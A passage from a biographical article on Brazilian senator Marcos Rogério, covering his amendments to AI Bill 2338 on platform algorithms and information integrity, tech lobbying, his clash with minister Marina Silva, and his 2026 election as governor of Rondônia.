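| 78 and 79 | 18 June | Scope of the law and rights of people affected by high-risk systems | In part |
| 120 | 3 July | Requirements for algorithmic impact assessments | In part |
| 151 | 2 December | Copyright | In part |
| 152 | 2 December | Protection of workers | No |
| 153 | 2 December | Platforms' AI systems and information integrity | In part |
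| 154 | 2 December | Reports of serious incidents | No |
| 157 | 2 December | Rules on online content | Yes |
| 158 | 2 December | Keeping the law up to date | In part |

The most important was No. 153. In response to it, Gomes removed internet platforms' AI systems from the high-risk list, including those that recommend and distribute content. He said the earlier wording was too generic and could have unwanted effects on freedom of expression and other rights. Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas had requested the same deletion in Nos. 165 and 183, so Marcos Rogério was not solely responsible for the change.

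Gomes also changed the grounds on which regulators could add systems to the high-risk list, removing harm to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. Removing freedom of expression is awkward for the amendment's supporters, because a regulator could no longer add a system to the list for suppressing lawful speech. Gomes also deleted a separate article on generative AI and information integrity.

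Amendment No. 154 dealt with a similar subject in the article that requires companies to report serious incidents. Gomes rejected it and kept the existing wording, saying the article was only about reporting.

Amendment No. 157 provided that only specific legislation could regulate online content in ways that might affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it. Gomes left the amendment off the list of accepted amendments that he filed on 3 December. The committee postponed that day's vote to 5 December, and by then he had accepted the amendment and added a new article 77.

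As an example of the combined effect, suppose a video app's algorithm chooses each user's next clip by predicting how long the user will watch. During an election campaign, it starts sending millions of people fabricated clips about voting because viewers tend to watch them to the end.

Under the November text, this algorithm would have been high-risk because it recommended content on a platform. The company would have had to be open about its data and check for discriminatory bias before any such episode. Even if Congress had left recommendation systems off the high-risk list, a regulator could have added them by citing the harm to the democratic process.

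Under the December text, the algorithm is not on the list, so the regulator can no longer use that argument. It might try one of the remaining grounds, but the company could answer that article 77 reserves the whole subject for a separate law, which Congress would then have to pass. Other parts of the bill would still help a little. Gomes had accepted a rule that AI-generated content must carry identifying marks, so the company whose tool made the clips would have to mark them.

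### The argument over information integrity

Marcos Rogério set out the legal case in the text of No. 157, *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (2024). He based it on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that Brazil has adopted into its own law. Under that article, a restriction on expression must be set out clearly in advance by law, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights or public order, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. He relied mainly on the first requirement, arguing that if a regulator could decide by its own rules how platforms should moderate or recommend content, the restriction would not come from a law.

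This is a serious argument against giving a regulator vague powers over speech, but a weaker defence of No. 157, which covers any regulation of online content that "may affect" expression. A duty to explain how a recommendation system works, or to test it for bias, doesn't restrict what anyone may say. Bill 2338 would itself be a law, so Congress could have met the first test by writing the duties in detail.

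In his speech to the committee on 5 December, Rogério concentrated on the phrase "information integrity". The bill described it in terms of the reliability, precision and consistency of information, and he asked who would have the power to decide what was reliable or precise. He said the government had recently given one of its own bodies the job of judging what was disinformation. He called this a kind of "ministry of truth" and said he had worked to keep the bill from reinforcing it. The Supreme Court was then hearing a case on Brazil's main internet law, the Marco Civil, and he insisted that only elected representatives could regulate such matters.

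Government senators praised Gomes's report as a whole but disliked these changes. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said he wanted to reopen Nos. 153 and 157 on the Senate floor. Humberto Costa of the Workers' Party called the disagreement artificial. He said the bill was about companies that make AI systems, not people who spread false stories, and that someone who asks such a system for an article, and perhaps pays for it, should get accurate information.

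Costa and Marcos Rogério were largely talking about different products. Costa's example was a chatbot, where a duty of accuracy resembles ordinary consumer protection, though someone would still have to judge what was accurate. Marcos Rogério was thinking of platforms that carry other people's speech, where the same duty could pressure companies to remove posts. A bill could have treated the two separately, but Gomes removed information integrity from the rules on platforms and also deleted the article applying it to generative AI, which was the part Costa cared about.

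Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, objected. Bia Barbosa, its advocacy coordinator for Latin America, told Núcleo that information integrity was a way to make AI systems more reliable, not a tool for making platforms moderate individual posts. In a statement quoted in the same Pulitzer Center article, the organisation blamed pressure from technology companies and far-right parties for the exclusion of moderation and recommendation systems from the law. "Exclusion" slightly overstates the effect of No. 153, which only took these systems off the high-risk list, but it is close to accurate for No. 153 and No. 157 combined.

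Marcos Rogério was more accommodating about copyright, the other large dispute. Artists wanted AI companies to pay for the works they used, and Rodrigues read out a list of musicians, actors and writers who supported Gomes's text, among them Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres. Marcos Rogério said he agreed with them on the substance and that people he knew had approached him about it. But he objected to putting the rules in the AI law, because Brazil already had a copyright law and rules in two statutes might conflict. He proposed an urgent separate bill that Congress could pass alongside the AI law. He did not press his own amendment on the subject in committee.

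Viana, the last to speak before the vote, said on behalf of all the committee's senators that only people who manipulate false news fail to defend information integrity. A few minutes earlier, one of those senators had spent much of a speech attacking the concept. The committee then approved the report by a symbolic vote, without counting individual votes.

### Company lobbying

Núcleo's account for the Pulitzer Center describes more than a year of pressure from companies, ministries and campaign groups. Technology companies had fought an earlier bill on fake news in their own names, but they tried to influence Bill 2338 through trade associations, law firms and lobbying groups. The National Confederation of Industry was especially active, and the development ministry also argued for more legal certainty to attract investment.

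Núcleo reported that Gomes rejected most of what the confederation and the ministry wanted on high-risk systems but accepted Marcos Rogério's amendment on the algorithms used by companies like YouTube, Google, X, TikTok and Meta. The amendment clearly benefits those companies. People working in or around the Senate told Núcleo it was "common knowledge" that technology companies drafted amendments for senators, but the outlet did not report that they had drafted his, and no other source cited here shows that they did.

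Some circumstances suggest that lobbyists may have circulated a draft. Marcos Rogério said in June that many sectors had brought demands to his office and that he had submitted a series of amendments. On 2 December, three senators from two parties asked for platforms' systems to be removed from the high-risk list. A lobbyists' draft would explain this, but so would ordinary coordination among opposition senators who had been complaining about censorship since July. Visitor lists might have helped settle the matter, but the Senate refused Núcleo's request for those covering 3 to 5 December on the ground that visitors' names were personal data.

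### The Senate vote

The committee had asked for urgent treatment, and the bill reached the Senate floor the same day, 5 December. The Senate postponed the decision until 10 December. Marcos Rogério had told the committee that he expected another fight over information integrity on the floor and that he might lose some of his gains in it.

The two sides settled instead. The Workers' Party, the Liberal Party and the Progressistas had each asked for a separate vote on an amendment, but all such requests were dropped before the decision. Gomes advised rejecting all 31 floor amendments still before the Senate. His committee text therefore passed with one drafting change, to article 44, and still included Nos. 153 and 157.

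The government kept the phrase "information integrity" in the bill. Rafael Zanatta, director of the research group Data Privacy Brazil, told Núcleo that the negotiations had dragged on because the government insisted on keeping the concept in at least some sections. The approved text defines it as an environment of reliable, diverse and accurate information that also promotes freedom of expression, but regulators could no longer classify a system as high-risk on the grounds that it harmed information integrity. Marcos Rogério, then leader of the opposition in the Senate, lost the argument over the phrase but won most of what he wanted on its legal effect. On 5 December he said that the text achieved balance "in good measure", if not completely.

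The official history lists four senators who voted against the bill: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Malta belonged to the Liberal Party, and Girão had written his own dissent in the pandemic inquiry. Marcos Rogério is not among the four, but there was no roll call, so no individual vote in favour is recorded for him either. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, which was still discussing it on 1 October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

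## Infrastructure Committee chairman and governor-elect, 2025 to 2026

The Infrastructure Committee elected Marcos Rogério chairman again on 19 February 2025, by acclamation, for a two-year term. He had no opponent because the parties had already divided up the committees in talks with Davi Alcolumbre, the Senate's new president. According to the Senate transcript, the Liberal Party got two, infrastructure and public security. Rogério succeeded Confúcio Moura, the other senator Rondônia elected in 2018.

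### Electricity bills and a toll road

In his first speech as chairman, he said the committee would focus on "whoever pays the bill", meaning the consumer. He thought electricity was probably the most sensitive subject for consumers and called taxes one of the villains behind its price. Diesel had just risen by about R$0.20 a litre, and he argued that higher freight costs would push up supermarket prices. Eduardo Braga of Amazonas, a former energy minister, told him that consumers could no longer bear the subsidies built into their bills and that he hoped for a structural reform that year.

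Several of the senators who came to congratulate him were from the left, including Weverton Rocha of the PDT, Marcos Rogério's former party. Rocha had known him since they were both in the Chamber. Chico Rodrigues of Roraima greeted him as, with luck, the future governor of Rondônia. By then, Marcos Rogério was also the farm caucus's political coordinator in the Senate, according to Agência FPA.

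The electricity reform that Braga wanted came with Law 15.269 that November, but it went through a joint committee of both houses, as provisional measures do. The Infrastructure Committee itself did less on electricity. On 17 June 2025 it approved Marcos Rogério's request for a hearing on "constraint-off", in which the grid operator orders power plants to cut their output. The hearing was to examine the effects on contracts, charges and consumers. The only bills the committee passed that day named highways and a viaduct, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 13ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Serviços de Infraestrutura* (2025).

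The same meeting included a long discussion of the BR-364, which trucks use to carry soya to the river port at Porto Velho. The federal government was handing 687 kilometres of it to a private operator. Jaime Bagattoli, Rondônia's other Liberal Party senator, said a truck would pay R$2,000 in tolls for that distance. Marcos Rogério added that a similar charge in neighbouring Mato Grosso would bring the total to R$4,000 and make the whole northern route for soya unviable. He rejected the argument that tolls spare people too poor to own a car, saying that their food, medicine and building materials all arrive by truck.

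By his own account, Rogério got part of what he wanted. The federal transport agency had softened some terms of the contract, and a discount for frequent users seemed to be on its way, but the ministry would not negotiate on trucks. As committee chairman he could summon and embarrass officials, but he had no power to rewrite the federal concession. He wanted to be governor, and the tolls gave him a grievance that most people in the state shared.

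### The Marina Silva hearing

The most widely reported event of his chairmanship took place on 27 May 2025, when the committee had invited Marina Silva, the environment minister, to discuss a proposed marine reserve on the equatorial margin, the stretch of northern coast where the oil industry wants to drill. Silva comes from the neighbouring state of Acre and had been a senator for 16 years.

The hearing soon moved on to roads and licensing. Omar Aziz, who had chaired the pandemic inquiry, blamed her for delays to the BR-319 highway between Manaus and Porto Velho. When she tried to explain a 119 per cent rise in deforestation along the unfinished stretch, he interrupted and called the figure false, according to Correio Braziliense (2025). He also blamed her "intransigence" for the Senate's approval of a bill to loosen environmental licensing. She replied that senators were responsible for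 their own votes.

The two went on arguing after Marcos Rogério called the next speaker. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he told Silva to hold a meeting of the government's team and have the debate there. When she continued, he remarked sarcastically on her manners and complained that she was pointing her finger. She said he would have liked her to be a submissive woman, and that she was not. He asked whether this was now about sexism, told her several times to respect him, and then said, "Put yourself in your place!"

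Eliziane Gama, a senator from Maranhão, protested at once and told Rogério to put himself in his own place. When Silva asked what her place was, he answered, "Minister of State."

Marcos Rogério immediately replied that he was not a sexist, that he had treated every minister who came to the committee with the greatest respect, and that Silva was quarrelling with Aziz, an ally of her own government. Silva answered a few minutes later that her place was defending the environment, which she had done since long before she became a minister, and that it was her hosts who had escalated the argument. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that Marcos Rogério had cut off her microphone several times and made ironic remarks about her complaints.

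The transcript shows that Rogério gave the "Minister of State" explanation within seconds, so he did not invent it later to calm the press. Even by that explanation, he was telling a guest to remember her rank. The phrase is as much of a put-down in Portuguese as in English, and he used it straight after criticising her manners. He had repeatedly tried to end Aziz's turn, but he had made no such remark about Aziz, who was shouting too.

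She stayed after this remark, although many short accounts suggest that she walked out over it, and answered a question from Chico Rodrigues at length. The next speaker, Plínio Valério of Amazonas, said that the woman deserved respect and the minister did not. She reminded him that he had earlier said in public that he had felt like strangling her, demanded an apology and said that she would leave if she did not get one. Marcos Rogério, who had been appealing for respect "on both sides", told her that she was provoking again and was free to leave. Valério refused to apologise, and she left.

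Marcos Rogério immediately announced that the committee would vote at its next session on summoning her. Unlike an invitation, a summons obliges a minister to attend. The request came from Lucas Barreto, a senator from Amapá, and concerned the licensing of an oil block off his state. Barreto withdrew it on 17 June, after the government's leader in the Senate reported that the Environment Committee would hear her on 8 July.

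President Lula supported her decision to leave, Correio Braziliense reported. The National Human Rights Council (CNDH), created by federal law, censured Marcos Rogério, Aziz and Valério the same day. Its *Nota Pública de Solidariedade e Apoio à Ministra Marina Silva* (2025) argued that telling a Black woman to know her place drew on a stereotype inherited from slavery. The council recommended that the Senate examine the three men's conduct under its ethics code and asked the prosecutor-general to consider whether they had committed a crime. The women's rights council, CNDM (2025), called for those involved to be held accountable. Neither council can punish a senator. Marcos Rogério was still chairing the committee on 19 May 2026, according to another Senado Federal transcript.

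### Bill 2338 in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber had set up a special committee on Bill 2338 on 20 May 2025, a week before that hearing. Luísa Canziani of Paraná chairs it, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro of Paraíba is the rapporteur. Deputies expected to vote at the end of 2025, but Ribeiro's report did not appear because the bill lacked political momentum, according to Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules*.

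Aos Fatos, a fact-checking outlet, counted lobbyists' visits using the Chamber's entry records, a kind of evidence the Senate had refused to give Núcleo. People working for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI visited at least 83 times between May and October 2025, and 15 committee members' offices received them. Some deputies argued for lighter rules on the day of a visit. The timing suggests influence but does not show that the visits changed anyone's mind. One of those deputies, Vitor Lippi, replied that his meeting came after the hearing where he spoke and that he had held his views for years.

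The delay continued into 2026. In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. He said that deputies were still drafting their text and that it had to be discussed with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) reported that there would be no vote until after the October elections, and none appears to have taken place by early December.

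Meanwhile, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. The bill would require transparency and audits for discrimination, and would let people request human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

The clauses from Marcos Rogério's amendments therefore remain in the only version of Bill 2338 that either house has passed, but they are not law. Ribeiro could keep or drop them. If the Chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own text. Marcos Rogério will probably have no vote on that, since he leaves the Senate in January. He did not mention AI in his February 2025 speech on the committee's agenda or in his message on election night in 2026.

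### The 2026 race for governor

Marcos Rogério's second campaign for governor carried more personal risk than his first. In 2022 he could return to the Senate if he lost, but in 2026 his Senate term was ending, so a defeat would have left him without office from February 2027. But he did not have to face a sitting governor, because Marcos Rocha had won twice in a row and could not stand again.

His running mate was Rodrigo Camargo, a Podemos state deputy who uses the title *delegado* (police chief). The choice resulted from an alliance with Léo Moraes, who is mayor of the state capital, Porto Velho, and leads Podemos in Rondônia. Rondônia Dinâmica reported that the party nominated Camargo.

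His two main opponents had both been mayors, Adailton Fúria in Cacoal and Hildon Chaves in Porto Velho. Both could therefore claim experience of running a government, while Marcos Rogério had spent his whole career in legislatures. Waldir Costa, a local columnist, made the same point after the election, in Rondônia Dinâmica's *Cresce a expectativa sobre a futura equipe do governador Marcos Rogério* (2026), but thought a well-chosen team could make up for his inexperience.

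Voters were not much troubled by it. This was the final count on 4 October:

| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcos Rogério | Liberal Party | 537,370 | 56.86% |
| Adailton Fúria | PSD | 189,547 | 20.06% |
| Hildon Chaves | União Brasil | 134,355 | 14.22% |
| Expedito Netto | Workers' Party | 72,851 | 7.71% |
| Pedro Abib | MDB | 6,591 | 0.70% |
| Samuel Costa | PSB | 4,344 | 0.46% |

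He received about 122,000 more votes than in the 2022 runoff, when he had only one opponent. Turnout was 990,313, or 78 per cent of the electorate.

He told supporters that night, as he thanked them, that Rondônia had chosen to "correct course". He promised to work for all 52 municipalities and to "unlock" the state, a vague promise that fits his complaints about roads and tolls. The national press linked the result to Bolsonaro. Larrubia (2026), for example, called him a *bolsonarista* in the subheading of *Marcos Rogério é eleito governador de Rondônia*.

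The other results in the state support that reading. Rondônia Dinâmica's *Rondônia define governador, senadores e novas bancadas nas eleições de 2026* (2026) reports that the Liberal Party won both Senate seats up for election, with 570,799 votes for Fernando Máximo and 474,226 for Bruno Scheid. Máximo received more votes than Marcos Rogério, but each voter had two votes for the Senate. Sílvia Cristina of the PP came third with 304,061. Because Bagattoli's term runs until 2031, the party will hold all three of the state's Senate seats. It also won three of Rondônia's eight seats in the Chamber of Deputies, and Podemos won two.

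### The handover

The electoral court must certify Marcos Rogério and Camargo as winners by 18 December 2026. This step, the *diplomação*, entitles them to take office on 6 January 2027. Governors used to take office on 1 January, but a constitutional amendment moved the date, starting with this election.

Rogério leaves the Senate less than four weeks before his term ends on 31 January. His alternate, Samuel Araújo, stands to inherit the seat for that period, which falls during the summer recess. Máximo and Scheid take office on 1 February.

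As of 7 November, Marcos Rogério had not announced any cabinet members. Lúcio Mosquini, a Liberal Party deputy who had just won re-election with 158,421 votes, the most of any candidate for the Chamber in Rondônia, was leading a 22-person transition team. Costa expected some of the team to get jobs in the government. He listed health first among the tasks ahead, followed by education, public works, security and agriculture.

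The Liberal Party will have seven of the 24 deputies in the state assembly, the largest group. Costa also wrote that this would give the new governor a majority, but Rogério will need at least six more votes to pass a contested bill. He will also have to deal with Lula, who won re-election in October and whose government controls the BR-364.
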